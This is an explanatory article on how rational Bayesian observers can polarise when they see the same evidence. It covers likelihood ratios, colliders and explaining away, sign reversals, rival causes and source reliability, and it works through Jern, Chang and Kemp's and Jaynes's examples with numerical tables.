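# Belief polarisation through explaining away: how the same evidence can move rational observers in opposite directions

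## Bayesian updating, causal graphs and polarisation

Belief polarisation occurs when two people who disagree about a claim look at the same evidence and each becomes more confident in their own view. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly as a symptom of bias. In a smaller body of work, psychologists, economists and philosophers argue that correct reasoning would produce some of it, because evidence often has more than one possible cause and people hold different beliefs about the other causes.

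Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, describe two doctors with one patient, who has either Disease 1 or Disease 2. Dr A thinks Disease 1 is more likely, and Dr B thinks Disease 2 is. Both then see a test result showing that the patient has high cholesterol, and Dr A becomes surer of Disease 1 while Dr B becomes surer of Disease 2. Whether at least one of them must have misread the result depends on what each believes about the causes of high cholesterol, and Bayes' rule shows exactly how.

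### Bayes' rule in odds form

A person's prior is the probability they give to a claim before taking a piece of evidence into account, and their posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Bayes' rule, which goes back to the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, connects the two. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.6 corresponds to odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. For a hypothesis H and data D, the rule reads:

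P(H | D) / P(not-H | D) = P(D | H) / P(D | not-H) × P(H) / P(not-H)

Here P(D | H) means the probability of D if H is true. The left-hand side is the posterior odds and the last fraction is the prior odds. The fraction between them is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Jern and colleagues give numbers that fit Dr A. The prior probability of Disease 1 is 0.6. The test has two possible outcomes, and Outcome 1 occurs in 90% of patients with Disease 1 and 10% of patients with Disease 2. Outcome 1 therefore has a likelihood ratio of 9, which raises Dr A's odds for Disease 1 from 1.5 to 13.5, a probability of about 0.93. Outcome 2 would have had a ratio of 1/9 and lowered the probability to about 0.14.

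The prior did not affect the direction of either change, because multiplying any positive number by 9 makes it larger and dividing it by 9 makes it smaller. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the general principle that evidence supports a hypothesis if and only if the evidence is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false.

The prior does affect the person's final belief. Judea Pearl's chapter *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* describes a burglar alarm that goes off in 95% of attempted burglaries and on 1% of nights without one. The likelihood ratio is 95, which is strong evidence by most standards. But if only one house in ten thousand suffers a burglary attempt on a given night, the alarm raises the probability of a burglary from 0.01% to just under 1%, so the householder should still think a burglary unlikely.

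### Two people with the same likelihood ratio

In a hypothetical case, four people with different priors see the doctors' test show Outcome 1. All four accept the 90% and 10% figures.

| Prior for Disease 1 | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Posterior for Disease 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 6 | 0.86 |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 13.5 | 0.93 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 81 | 0.99 |

Everyone moves up. If the second row is Dr B, then Dr B should have abandoned Disease 2 and joined Dr A.

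The result does not depend on these numbers. A little algebra turns Bayes' rule into an expression for the change in belief:

P(H | D) − P(H) = P(H) × P(not-H) × (P(D | H) − P(D | not-H)) / P(D)

For anyone who is not already certain about H, the factors outside the bracket are positive, so the change has the same sign as the bracket. Two people who agree on how probable the data are under each hypothesis have the same bracket, so they cannot move in opposite directions. *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, an earlier conference paper by Jern, Chang and Kemp, reaches this conclusion by multiplying the two people's changes together. The product has the same sign as the bracket squared, which cannot be negative.

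The discussion so far concerns a hypothesis that is either true or false. Many disagreements are about quantities, such as how well a child reads, and whether two people's beliefs move in opposite directions then depends on what counts as moving up. Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff (2011), in *Polarization and Ambiguity*, use a strict test. A person's belief moves up if the probability that the quantity lies above a given threshold does not fall for any threshold and rises for at least one. They prove that when two people agree on the likelihoods and both use Bayes' rule, the one with the higher belief cannot move up in this sense while the other moves down.

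Average estimates, however, can move in opposite directions. Suppose reading ability is 1, 2 or 3, and a test result rules out 2 and is equally probable under 1 and 3. One teacher starts with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 for the three levels, and another with 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The first teacher's average estimate rises from 2.3 to 2.6 and the second's falls from 1.7 to 1.4, although they agree completely about what the result means. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the first teacher has also become more confident that the child is at level 1. But an experimenter who asked only for a best guess would record polarisation.

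With a true-or-false hypothesis, the same evidence can move two observers in opposite directions only if they assign it different likelihood ratios. Such differences arise easily. In *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, two managers learn that an employee named Carol scored 50 on an aptitude test. Alice, who already thought well of Carol, knows that the maximum is 60 and is impressed. Bob, who did not think well of Carol, assumes the score is a percentage and is unimpressed. Bob is wrong about the test, but neither manager reasoned badly from their beliefs about it.

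Pearl's chapter allows for this in principle, since the likelihood ratio can depend on a person's background knowledge. It also explains why textbook examples seldom look like Carol's. Doctors tend to treat a symptom as a stable characteristic of the disease, so they can estimate the chance of the symptom given the disease without considering epidemics, past illnesses or faulty equipment. This useful habit makes Bayes' rule practical, but where it fails, two careful people can interpret the same test result in opposite ways.

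### Causal graphs

Two people's beliefs can trivially move in opposite directions if one of them misreads the scale of a test, since that person has made a mistake about the evidence. It is harder to explain how their beliefs can move apart when they agree on how everything works. Researchers use causal graphs, also known as Bayesian networks, to specify what this agreement covers.

A causal graph consists of variables joined by arrows that run from cause to effect. Following the arrows never leads from a variable back to itself. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing directly into it, and a root is a variable without parents. Each variable has a probability table. A root's table gives its prior probabilities, and any other variable's table gives its probabilities for each combination of its parents' values. The probability of any complete assignment of values to the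 variables is the product of the matching entries from all the tables (Zhang, *Fundamental Probabilistic Graphical Models*).

The doctors' first model has one arrow, from the disease H to the test result D. In the probability tables above, Disease 1 has probability 0.6 and Disease 2 has probability 0.4, while Outcome 1 has probability 0.9 under Disease 1 and 0.1 under Disease 2. The probability that the patient has Disease 1 and the test shows Outcome 1 is therefore 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. For Disease 2 and Outcome 1, it is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. Given Outcome 1, the probability of Disease 1 is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04), or about 0.93, which matches the earlier calculation using odds.

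Three variables joined by two arrows can form three patterns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example, and a grill with two burners can illustrate all three patterns.

- **Chain.** The knob sets the gas level, and the gas level sets the height of the flame. The position of the knob is informative about the flame, but for someone who already knows the gas level it adds nothing.
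- **Common cause.** One gas supply feeds both burners. A weak flame on the left suggests a weak flame on the right, and again the link disappears for someone who knows the gas level.
- **Collider.** A flame needs both gas and a press of the igniter, so two arrows point into it. Here the dependence runs the other way round. If people press the igniter regardless of the gas, then knowing about one is no guide to the other until someone looks at the flame. Once a cook sees that there is no flame, finding the gas turned off makes it less likely that the igniter was at fault.

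This last effect is explaining away, in which support for one cause lowers the probability of another once their common effect is known. In larger graphs the three patterns combine into a general test called d-separation, which DAGitty's *d-Separation Without Tears* presents as a search for connecting paths. A path carries dependence between its ends unless something blocks it. A known variable in the middle of a chain or at a common cause blocks the path. A collider also blocks it, unless the value of the collider or of any variable downstream of it is known.

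Jern and colleagues use graphs to specify how much two people agree on. Both accept the same variables, arrows and tables, except that they may disagree about the prior probabilities of the roots. According to the summary in *Change My View?* (2026), the philosopher Freeborn's model of polarising groups makes much the same assumptions, since its members agree on the structure of the network and on how reliable the shared evidence is. The managers' dispute can count as reasonable under Jern and colleagues' rule if the scale of the aptitude test is added to the graph as a separate variable. Alice and Bob then agree on what a score of 50 would mean on each scale, and differ only about which scale the test uses.

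Under the rule, the doctors cannot disagree about the likelihood ratio, because the disease is the only root in their one-arrow graph. If they do disagree about it and both are reasoning correctly, something besides the disease must affect the test result.

### Kinds of joint belief change

Two people who both change their minds about H must do so either in the same direction, which is parallel updating, or in opposite directions. Jern and colleagues call the second case contrary updating, and "opposite updating" means the same thing. It occurs when the product of the two changes is negative:

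(P_A(H | D) − P_A(H)) × (P_B(H | D) − P_B(H)) < 0

Opposite updating is called convergence if the person with the stronger belief in H becomes less confident in it while the other becomes more confident. It is called divergence if the person with the stronger belief becomes more confident and the other less. Belief polarisation is divergence between people who began on opposite sides.

| Outcome | Person A | Person B |
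|---|---|---|
| Parallel updating | 0.60 to 0.93 | 0.40 to 0.86 |
| Convergence | 0.80 to 0.60 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| Divergence without polarisation | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.60 to 0.55 |
| Belief polarisation | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.40 to 0.20 |

These labels describe the direction in which each belief moves, so a widening gap is not enough to show opposite updating. Suppose two people with priors of 0.10 and 0.01 both accept a likelihood ratio of 9. Their posteriors are 0.50 and about 0.08. The gap between them has grown from 9 percentage points to 42, yet both moved up, as the theorem requires. Divergence, so defined, also excludes pairs whose beliefs change order, as *Belief patterns with information processing* (2024) points out. If A goes from 0.6 to 0.2 while B goes from 0.4 to 0.8, the gap between them triples, but the definitions classify this as convergence.

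Under the one-arrow graph, shared evidence cannot move people's beliefs in opposite directions, whether further apart or towards the middle. Someone who sees one result with a likelihood ratio of 9 and an independent one with a ratio of 1/9 should multiply the two, get 1, and leave their belief unchanged, whatever their prior. The graph therefore doesn't support the older textbook opinion, which favoured convergence over divergence. *Bayesian Belief Polarization* cites the psychologist Jonathan Baron, who expected mixed evidence to bring beliefs towards the middle of the range.

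Experiments on polarisation compare groups. Benoît and Dubra (2019), in *Apparent Bias*, distinguish pairwise polarisation, in which two particular people move apart, from population polarisation, in which initial believers tend to become more confident and initial doubters less so. Population polarisation is much harder to explain. Suppose that half the believers and half the doubters read an ambiguous report as favourable. Many pairs will move apart, but about as many will move together, and each camp's average belief will stay the same. For the camps to separate, people's readings of the report have to correlate with their prior beliefs. Benoît and Dubra argue that experimenters inferred bias from this pattern rather than from the mere existence of diverging pairs. A rational account therefore has to explain why the pattern arises.

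### Shared evidence and separate evidence

People also diverge, unsurprisingly, when they see different evidence. Suppose two people start at 0.5 and each run the doctors' test once, on separate samples from the same patient. One gets Outcome 1 and moves to 0.9, and the other gets Outcome 2 and moves to 0.1. If they then share their results, both return to 0.5. Echo chambers work the same way, except that the two sides don't share their evidence.

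Researchers dispute how much real disagreement comes from people seeing different evidence. Danenberg (2025), in *Bayesian Polarization*, cites research which found that people select their online news less narrowly than is popularly believed, and an experimental study that found no link between exposure to online echo chambers and polarisation. He also cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 67% of Americans attributed partisan disagreement over basic facts mainly to different interpretations of the same information. The survey measures what Americans think the cause is, which is weaker evidence than a measurement of the cause, but it suggests that disagreement over shared evidence is a familiar experience.

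It is not always clear whether two people have the same evidence. *Belief patterns with information processing* has a model in which two people receive the same two-part signal and polarise only if one of them stops after the first part while the other takes in both, so they have not absorbed the same evidence. Endre Begby's *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers* objects that work on reactions to mixed evidence omits deliberation, in which the parties exchange information with each other. The doctors' example does omit deliberation, but this is useful because it holds the evidence fixed, so any opposite movement has to come from what the two people believed beforehand.

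### The charge of irrationality

The best-known statement of the older view is in Ross and Anderson's 1982 handbook chapter, *Shortcomings in the attribution process*. Lee Ross had helped run the 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same conflicting studies and each camp grew more convinced. Jern and colleagues quote Ross and Anderson's claim that such polarisation is "in contrast to any normative strategy imaginable" for taking in new evidence. A normative strategy here is a rule for how people ought to revise their beliefs, and Bayes' rule is the usual candidate.

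Ross and Anderson are right about two people who share a likelihood ratio, as the algebra above proves. Jern and colleagues suspect that many researchers had this case in mind without saying so, and treated the hypothesis and the data as the only variables. But Ross and Anderson's claim covers every imaginable strategy, so one example of two people who follow Bayes' rule, agree on how the evidence arises and still polarise would refute it.

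Such an example would not establish how the 1979 participants reasoned. A rational model might fail to fit the results, or it might fit them even though the participants were doing something else. Jern and colleagues offer their models of the death penalty study as explanations that the data cannot rule out, and do not claim that the participants reasoned that way.

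## How two causes of one effect send beliefs in opposite directions

In Jern and colleagues' example, the two doctors disagree about the patient's blood sugar, a second cause of the test result. Suppose that a high cholesterol reading is most common in patients who have Disease 1 and low blood sugar, and in patients who have Disease 2 and high blood sugar. Then, even if both doctors understand the test, the one who expects low blood sugar should read the result as a sign of Disease 1, and the one who expects high blood sugar should read it as a sign of Disease 2.

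The graph for this case is a collider, with arrows from the disease H and the blood sugar V into the test result D. But not all colliders can send beliefs in opposite directions. In the most familiar ones, where either cause can produce the effect, two observers' beliefs may end up very far apart, but one never rises while the other falls.

### Explaining away

Druzdzel and Henrion (2013), in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*, illustrate explaining away with a harvest. Whether a farmer used fertiliser in early spring is unrelated to the weather over the following months, but both affect the crop. Someone who knows that the crop was extremely good, and then learns that the weather was extraordinary, should think it less likely that the farmer used an efficient fertiliser. They credit the idea to Henrion (1986) and Pearl (1988).

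The pattern is common but not universal. Wellman and Henrion (1993), in *Explaining 'explaining away'*, identified the property that decides whether it holds, which they call product synergy. When H, V and D are each either true or false, and H and V are independent beforehand, explaining away occurs if

P(D | H, V) × P(D | not-H, not-V) < P(D | H, not-V) × P(D | not-H, V)

If the left-hand side is larger, confirming one cause instead makes the other more likely. If the two sides are equal, learning about one cause doesn't change the probability of the other.

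The simplest case is an effect that occurs whenever at least one of two causes is present. Suppose that a lawn is wet in the morning if it rained overnight (H) or the sprinkler ran (V), and dry otherwise. Nora and Omar both put the probability of rain at 0.1, and both think that whether the sprinkler runs is independent of the weather. Nora believes the sprinkler is broken and puts the probability that it ran at 0.01. Omar believes it has a timer and puts that probability at 0.9. They then both see that the lawn is wet.

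If it rained, the grass is certain to be wet. If it didn't, the grass is wet only if the sprinkler ran, so P(D | not-H) is the observer's probability that the sprinkler ran.

| | P(sprinkler) | Likelihood ratio for rain | Rain, before | Rain, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 0.01 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| Omar | 0.90 | 1.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Nora and Omar started with the same estimate of the chance of rain, and their estimates are now 81 percentage points apart. Both estimates rose, but Omar's rose very little because he already had another explanation for the wet grass.

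The same thing happens if Nora learns about the causes one at a time. Suppose she sees the wet grass, then goes outside and finds that the sprinkler ran. The lawn would have been wet with or without rain, so the wet grass no longer supports rain, and her probability of rain falls from 0.92 back to her prior of 0.10. It doesn't fall any further, because the wet grass is still not evidence against rain.

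### Why ordinary explaining away cannot reverse an update

This limit holds for any table of probabilities in which H never makes D less likely. Write v for an observer's probability that V is true. If the observer regards H and V as independent, v is the same whether or not H is true, and the probability of the data under each hypothesis is a weighted average:

P(D | H) = v × P(D | H, V) + (1 − v) × P(D | H, not-V)

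P(D | not-H) = v × P(D | not-H, V) + (1 − v) × P(D | not-H, not-V)

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one gives

P(D | H) − P(D | not-H) = v × [P(D | H, V) − P(D | not-H, V)] + (1 − v) × [P(D | H, not-V) − P(D | not-H, not-V)]

The sign of the left-hand side determines whether belief in H rises or falls. Each square bracket is the difference H makes to the probability of D, one when V is true and the other when V is false. If H never makes D less likely, neither bracket is negative. The weights v and 1 − v aren't negative either, so the sum can't be negative. Seeing D therefore can't lower either observer's belief in H, whatever they believe about V, though it may raise one observer's belief a great deal and leave the other's unchanged.

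Druzdzel and Henrion call the premise of this proof positive influence, meaning that the presence of a cause never makes the effect less likely, whatever the state of the other causes. The proof extends to any number of other causes, provided the observer thinks they are independent of H. The difference is then an average over all combinations of those causes, and it can't be negative because none of the numbers being averaged is negative.

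Many applied models, such as noisy-OR models, meet the condition by construction. In a noisy-OR model, each cause that is present has its own independent chance of producing the effect, and the effect occurs if at least one cause produces it. There may also be a small "leak" probability that the effect occurs with no cause present. Druzdzel and Henrion prove that the causes in such a model always explain each other away once the effect has occurred. But noisy-OR models also rule out opposite updating, because adding a cause never makes the effect less likely.

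In a noisy-OR model, Nora and Omar's different opinions of the sprinkler matter only when the grass is wet. When it is dry, they update their beliefs about rain in the same way. Suppose rain wets the lawn with probability 0.8. For both of them, dry grass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 for rain, because the sprinkler's factor appears in both likelihoods and cancels.

Explaining away is in one respect the more fragile of the two results, because an unobserved cause can reverse it. Druzdzel and Henrion construct a case with three causes, A, B and X, each of which has a positive influence on the effect. For someone who knows whether X is present, A and B explain each other away. But for someone who gives X a probability of 0.5, learning that B is present makes A more likely. If A and B also start at 0.5, seeing the effect raises A to 0.65, and then learning that B is present raises it to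 0.66. An unobserved cause cannot turn the effect into evidence against A, because the proof above already averages over unobserved causes.

### Sign reversals and the threshold

The same equation gives the condition for opposite updating. Belief in H rises when

v × [P(D | H, V) − P(D | not-H, V)] + (1 − v) × [P(D | H, not-V) − P(D | not-H, not-V)] > 0

and falls when the left-hand side is negative. For one observer to go up and another to go down, the two brackets must have opposite signs. In other words, the evidence must favour H when the second cause is in one state and count against H when it is in the other. This is a sign reversal. Suppose the bracket for V true is positive, with size a, and the bracket for V false is negative, with size b. Then belief in H rises if v is greater than b / (a + b) and falls if v is smaller. The two observers must also have values of v on either side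 of that threshold.

Jern and colleagues have an example that meets both conditions. It involves the managers Alice and Bob again, who are deciding whether to promote Carol. Carol's résumé now lists an entry in *The Directory of Notable People*. H is that Carol is qualified, V is that the Directory is a reputable publication, and D is the entry on the résumé. Alice and Bob agree on how likely the entry is in each case:

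| | Carol is qualified | Carol is unqualified |
|---|---|---|
| Directory is reputable | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Directory is disreputable | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The reasoning behind the numbers is that a reputable directory would list only qualified people, while only an unqualified person would pad a résumé with a disreputable one. The difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in Carol's favour if the Directory is reputable, and 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 if it is disreputable. The threshold is 0.4 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 1/3. Reading the résumé should therefore raise an observer's opinion of Carol if they give the Directory a better than one-in-three chance of being reputable, and lower it if they give it a worse chance.

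Suppose Alice gives it a probability of 0.9 and Bob gives it 0.1, and their initial probabilities that Carol is qualified are 0.60 and 0.40. For Alice, the entry has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 if Carol is qualified and 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14 if she isn't. The likelihood ratio is about 5.9, so Alice's belief rises from 0.60 to 0.90. For Bob, the two probabilities are 0.18 and 0.46, so the ratio is about 0.39 and his belief falls from 0.40 to 0.21. The same résumé entry has moved their beliefs further apart, even though they agree on every number in the table.

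Carol's choice to include D on her résumé matters. If a disreputable directory printed the name of anyone who paid, and qualified people paid as often as unqualified ones, the lower row of the table would contain two equal numbers. Bob would then give the entry only a little weight, in Carol's favour. For his opinion of her to fall, he has to regard the entry as a bad sign, not just as uninformative. The strength of the reversal matters too. If the 0.5 in the table were 0.15, the threshold would drop from 1/3 to about 0.06, and only a manager who was nearly certain that the Directory was disreputable would hold the entry against Carol.

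The threshold does not depend on the prior for H. In a collider, whether a person's belief in H rises or falls therefore depends on their prior for V and not on their prior for H, which Henderson and Gebharter call somewhat counterintuitive in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*. Two managers who both started at 0.50 would still separate, to 0.85 and 0.28. If Alice and Bob exchanged their opinions of Carol but kept their opinions of the Directory, Alice would rise from 0.40 to 0.80 and Bob would fall from 0.60 to 0.37, which counts as convergence under Jern and colleagues' definitions. The people who favour Carol would separate as a group from those who don't only if her supporters were the ones who trusted the Directory. The collider allows this correlation but gives no reason for it, and Benoît and Dubra said a rational account must explain it.

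If the résumé had no entry, Alice and Bob would each move in the direction of the other's initial opinion, Alice from 0.60 to 0.24 and Bob from 0.40 to 0.50. Before reading the résumé, a Bayesian cannot expect their own belief to move in a particular direction, so if an entry would raise Alice's opinion of Carol, a missing entry has to lower it. Whenever evidence has two possible outcomes and the first would drive two people apart, the second would move each person in the direction of the other's initial opinion.

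Alice and Bob also revise their opinions of the Directory. The table is symmetrical in H and V, so the same one-in-three threshold applies. Anyone who gives Carol a better than one-in-three chance of being qualified should think more highly of the Directory for listing her. Both managers give her a better chance than that, so Alice's probability that the Directory is reputable rises from 0.90 to 0.95 and Bob's from 0.10 to 0.12, even though their beliefs about Carol move apart.

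### How a sign reversal differs from ordinary explaining away

Every sign reversal involves explaining away, though one of the causes may have to be relabelled to show it. In the Directory's table, the larger numbers are 0.9 in the upper row and 0.5 in the lower, and their product is 0.45. The smaller number is 0.1 in both rows, which gives a product of 0.01. By Wellman and Henrion's condition, this is the opposite of explaining away, since good news about the Directory is good news about Carol. But if V stands for the Directory being *disreputable*, the inequality reverses, and the Directory's disrepute explains away the entry. The same multiplication works for any sign reversal. However, explaining away can occur without a sign reversal, as the wet lawn shows.

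The difference is clearest when someone learns the state of V outright. When Nora found that the sprinkler had run, her belief in rain returned to its prior of 0.10. If Alice discovers that the Directory is disreputable, her belief in Carol falls from 0.90 to 0.23, below its prior of 0.60, because an entry in a disreputable directory is evidence against Carol.

How often real evidence has this structure is a separate question, and some of the published probability tables are rather artificial. In Henderson and Gebharter's version of the doctors' case, a test comes back positive for 90% of patients with the disease and high blood sugar, 10% with the disease and low blood sugar, 30% with high blood sugar alone and 80% with neither. The threshold probability of high blood sugar is about 0.54. A positive result raises the probability of disease from 0.8 to 0.88 for a doctor who also gives high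 blood sugar a probability of 0.8, and lowers it from 0.2 to 0.08 for one who also gives high blood sugar a probability of 0.2. The arithmetic is right, but the test would be an odd one to use, because a doctor with no idea about the patient's blood sugar should treat a positive result as weak evidence that the patient is healthy.

Jern and colleagues' chess example is more natural. Smith and Jones have left an unfinished game in the faculty lounge, and two colleagues who glance at the board agree that white is winning. One believes that Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player. The other believes that Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is. If the stronger player is equally likely to be ahead with either colour, the brackets are equal in size and opposite in sign, and the threshold is exactly 1/2. The colleagues' beliefs can diverge without anyone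 suspecting anyone else, because the interpretation of the evidence depends on a fact that they don't know. Similarly, a referee's polite but unenthusiastic letter is a good sign if the referee is grudging with praise and a bad sign if the referee is generous with it.

### Rival causes

Opposite updating can also occur without a sign reversal if the observers don't regard the two causes as independent. In the extreme case, the two causes are rivals and at most one can be true.

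Suppose two surveyors inspect a house with a damp problem. They agree that it has a leaking pipe (H), a leaking roof (V), or neither, but not both. They also agree that a damp patch near the ceiling (D) has a probability of 0.6 if the pipe is leaking, 0.9 if the roof is, and 0.1 if neither is. Both give a leaking pipe a probability of 0.40. One has seen the roof and thinks it is sound, and the other thinks it is in poor condition. Then they find a damp patch near the ceiling.

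| | Pipe | Roof | Neither | P(damp patch) | Pipe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyor who thinks the roof sound | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.348 | 0.69 |
| Surveyor who suspects the roof | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.732 | 0.33 |

The last column is 0.40 × 0.6 divided by the probability of the damp patch. The surveyors began in agreement about the pipe, but the same patch made one more confident that it was leaking and the other less confident. A leaking pipe and a leaking roof each make a damp patch more likely, and nothing in the set-up resembles a disreputable directory.

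The direction depends on what each surveyor would expect to see if the pipe were *not* leaking. The surveyor who thinks the roof is sound would then most likely expect no leak, and would give the patch a probability of 0.18. The surveyor who suspects the roof would most likely expect a roof leak, and would give the patch a probability of 0.82. Both would give it a probability of 0.6 if the pipe were leaking, so seeing the patch makes the first surveyor more confident that the pipe is leaking and the second less confident.

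Evidence D raises an observer's belief in H if P(D | H) is greater than P(D). When H has a rival, observers can update in opposite directions only if P(D | H) lies between the probability of D under the rival and its probability under neither cause. Here the patch has a probability of 0.6 if the pipe leaks, 0.9 if the roof leaks and 0.1 if neither does. A surveyor's belief in the leaking pipe rises if they think the roof has a less than 0.625 probability of leaking when the pipe is sound. If a leaking roof gave the patch a probability of only 0.5, both surveyors would become more confident that the pipe leaks.

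The proof that H cannot fall does not apply to rival causes, because it assumed that v is the same whether or not H is true. The surveyor who suspects the roof gives it a probability of 0.9 if the pipe is sound and zero if the pipe is leaking. This dependence between the causes exists before anyone sees the evidence, and a bare collider cannot represent it because it connects H and V only through D. In ordinary explaining away, independent causes compete only once the effect has been observed, and the less favoured cause falls back towards its prior. When the causes are rivals, the probability that one gains is taken directly from the others, so a cause can finish below its prior.

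Adding an arrow from V to H would represent the dependence but break Jern and colleagues' rule, which allows people to disagree only about the priors of the roots. The surveyors would also disagree about the probability that the pipe is leaking when the roof is sound (0.43 for one and 0.87 for the other), and the rule requires them to agree on that conditional probability. A better graph has a single root, the fault, with three possible values: pipe, roof and neither. The damp patch depends on the fault, and the fault's value determines whether the pipe is leaking. The surveyors then disagree only about the prior for the fault, as the rule allows.

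### Noisy sources and misleading sources

People learn most of what they know about public affairs from other people, so the source is an obvious candidate for the second cause. A report depends on whether the claim is true and on what kind of source made it. Henderson and Gebharter argue that an explanation based on the source is more general than one based on a special belief, about a directory or a blood-sugar level, that a person may not hold. People plausibly always have some opinion about how reliable their sources are.

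Their model, which they take from the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann, has two kinds of source. A reliable source reports that H is true if it is, and never otherwise. An unreliable source behaves like a randomiser and reports that H is true with probability *a*, whatever the facts. If an observer thinks the source reliable with probability r, then a report in favour of H has a likelihood ratio of

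1 + r / (a × (1 − r))

This is greater than 1 for any r above zero. With *a* at 0.4, someone who gives the source a 90% chance of being reliable has a ratio of 23.5, and someone who gives it 10% has a ratio of about 1.28. Both should move towards the report. In terms of the threshold condition, the bracket for a reliable source is 1 and the bracket for an unreliable one is 0, so there is no sign reversal. A single report from a source that is at worst noisy cannot polarise two people about H, however little one of them trusts it. (Two conflicting reports can, if each person trusts a different source.)

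The same report can polarise observers about its source. A reliable source would report H with probability P(H), and an unreliable one with probability *a*, so the report raises an observer's trust in the source if their prior for H is above *a* and lowers it if their prior is below *a*. Suppose that *a* is 0.5 and that two jurors each give a witness a 50% chance of being reliable. The first juror thinks the defendant is 70% likely to be guilty, and the second thinks 30%. After the witness testifies that the defendant is guilty, the first juror gives the witness a 58% chance of being reliable, and the second gives 38%. Both become more confident of guilt, the first moving from 70% to 88% and the second from 30% to 56%. The second juror can consistently trust the witness less and believe the accusation more, because a witness who may be guessing is still somewhat more likely to accuse a guilty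 person than an innocent one.

The update reverses only if the source is less accurate than a guess. Suppose an honest source reports correctly 90% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, while a misleading source is correct only 30% of the time. The brackets are 0.8 and −0.4, as in the Directory's table, and the threshold is again 1/3. Someone who gives the source less than a one-in-three chance of being honest should become less confident of whatever it reports.

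Treating a statement as evidence against what it claims takes a stronger form of distrust than people usually mean when they call a source biased. A lobbyist who would say that a chemical is safe whatever the studies found is biased, but the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a listener who knows this should disregard it. To take the statement as evidence of danger, the listener has to think the lobbyist *more* likely to make it if the chemical is dangerous. This could happen if, for example, the company pays for reassurance only when it has something to hide. Jern and colleagues mention a suspect whose alibi includes a detail that only the culprit would know. A detective familiar with the case takes the alibi as evidence of guilt, while a newcomer would take it as evidence of innocence.

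*Why Bayesian agents polarize* reaches a similar conclusion using Laputa, a model in which simulated agents share information through a social network and revise their trust in one another. Groups in Laputa polarise readily. The paper attributes this to agents updating on the basis of what they expected to hear, while allowing for the possibility that a source can be systematically biased. Researchers who fitted models to surveys on climate change likewise inferred that some respondents believe climate scientists mislead people.

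### Jaynes on diverging views

The physicist E. T. Jaynes discussed most of these ideas in chapter 5 of *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003), in a passage that the blog post *Converging and diverging views* (2009) reproduces at length. He argues that shared information brings people closer together in special cases but not in general, however agreement is measured. In his example, Mr A believes a controversial proposition S and Mr B doubts it. One might expect data supporting S to move Mr B towards Mr A, who can hardly become more certain, and data against S to move Mr A towards Mr B. That reasoning assumes that they agree about whether the data support S.

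They might not, he argues, because people seldom observe the event itself. A viewer of the evening news learns only that a reporter has claimed something happened. Scientists reach agreement quickly, in his view, because they have good reason to trust one another. He estimates that, with hundreds of new reports a month, only about one published experiment in a decade turns out to be wrong, which now looks very optimistic. In politics, he thinks, almost everyone suspects almost every source, so the same broadcast can divide its audience.

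The XYZ Homework edition of Brian Blais's textbook *Statistical Inference for Everyone* works through Jaynes's main example. Mr N announces on television that a commonly used drug is unsafe. Three viewers agree that he would certainly make the announcement if the drug were unsafe, but they disagree about how likely he would be to make it if the drug were safe.

| Viewer | Drug is safe, before | P(announcement if safe) | Drug is safe, after |
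|---|---|---|---|
| A, who trusts Mr N | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.083 |
| B, who is mildly distrustful | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.032 |
| C, who is strongly distrustful | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.899 |

Viewers A and C started in agreement and are now 82 points apart, while A and B, who started 80 points apart, nearly agree. This shows that shared news can widen a disagreement, but the viewers didn't update in opposite directions, because all three think the drug less safe than before. The example has the same structure as the wet lawn. The announcement occurs if the drug is unsafe or if Mr N would have made it anyway. Viewer A gives those two causes probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01, and ends with the same 0.92 for an unsafe drug that Nora had for rain.

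No amount of distrust of this kind could make viewer C more confident that the drug is safe. All three viewers think Mr N would be certain to speak if the drug were unsafe, so the announcement can't be more probable if the drug is safe. To become more confident, a viewer would need a different theory of Mr N. Suppose a fourth viewer thinks a competitor pays him to attack drugs that are good enough to threaten its sales, and so gives the announcement a probability of 0.6 if the drug is safe and 0.3 if it isn't. That viewer's probability that the drug is safe would rise from 0.90 to 0.95, while viewer A's would fall from 0.90 to 0.08.

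Jaynes claims that testimony can backfire. In his example, a researcher reports that a Mrs Stewart performed an astonishing feat of extrasensory perception under fully adequate precautions against error and deception. Jaynes argues that if a listener thinks this less probable than being deceived, the report will push the listener's belief away from the conclusion the researcher wanted to establish. But that condition is not enough to lower belief in the feat itself. A genuine feat and a deception are rivals, so the rule for rival causes applies. Suppose a listener gives the genuine feat a probability of 0.01, deception 0.10 and neither 0.89, and thinks that a feat or a deception would each certainly lead to the report and that nothing else would. After the report, the probability of deception rises to 0.91, but the probability of a genuine feat also rises, from 0.01 to 0.09.

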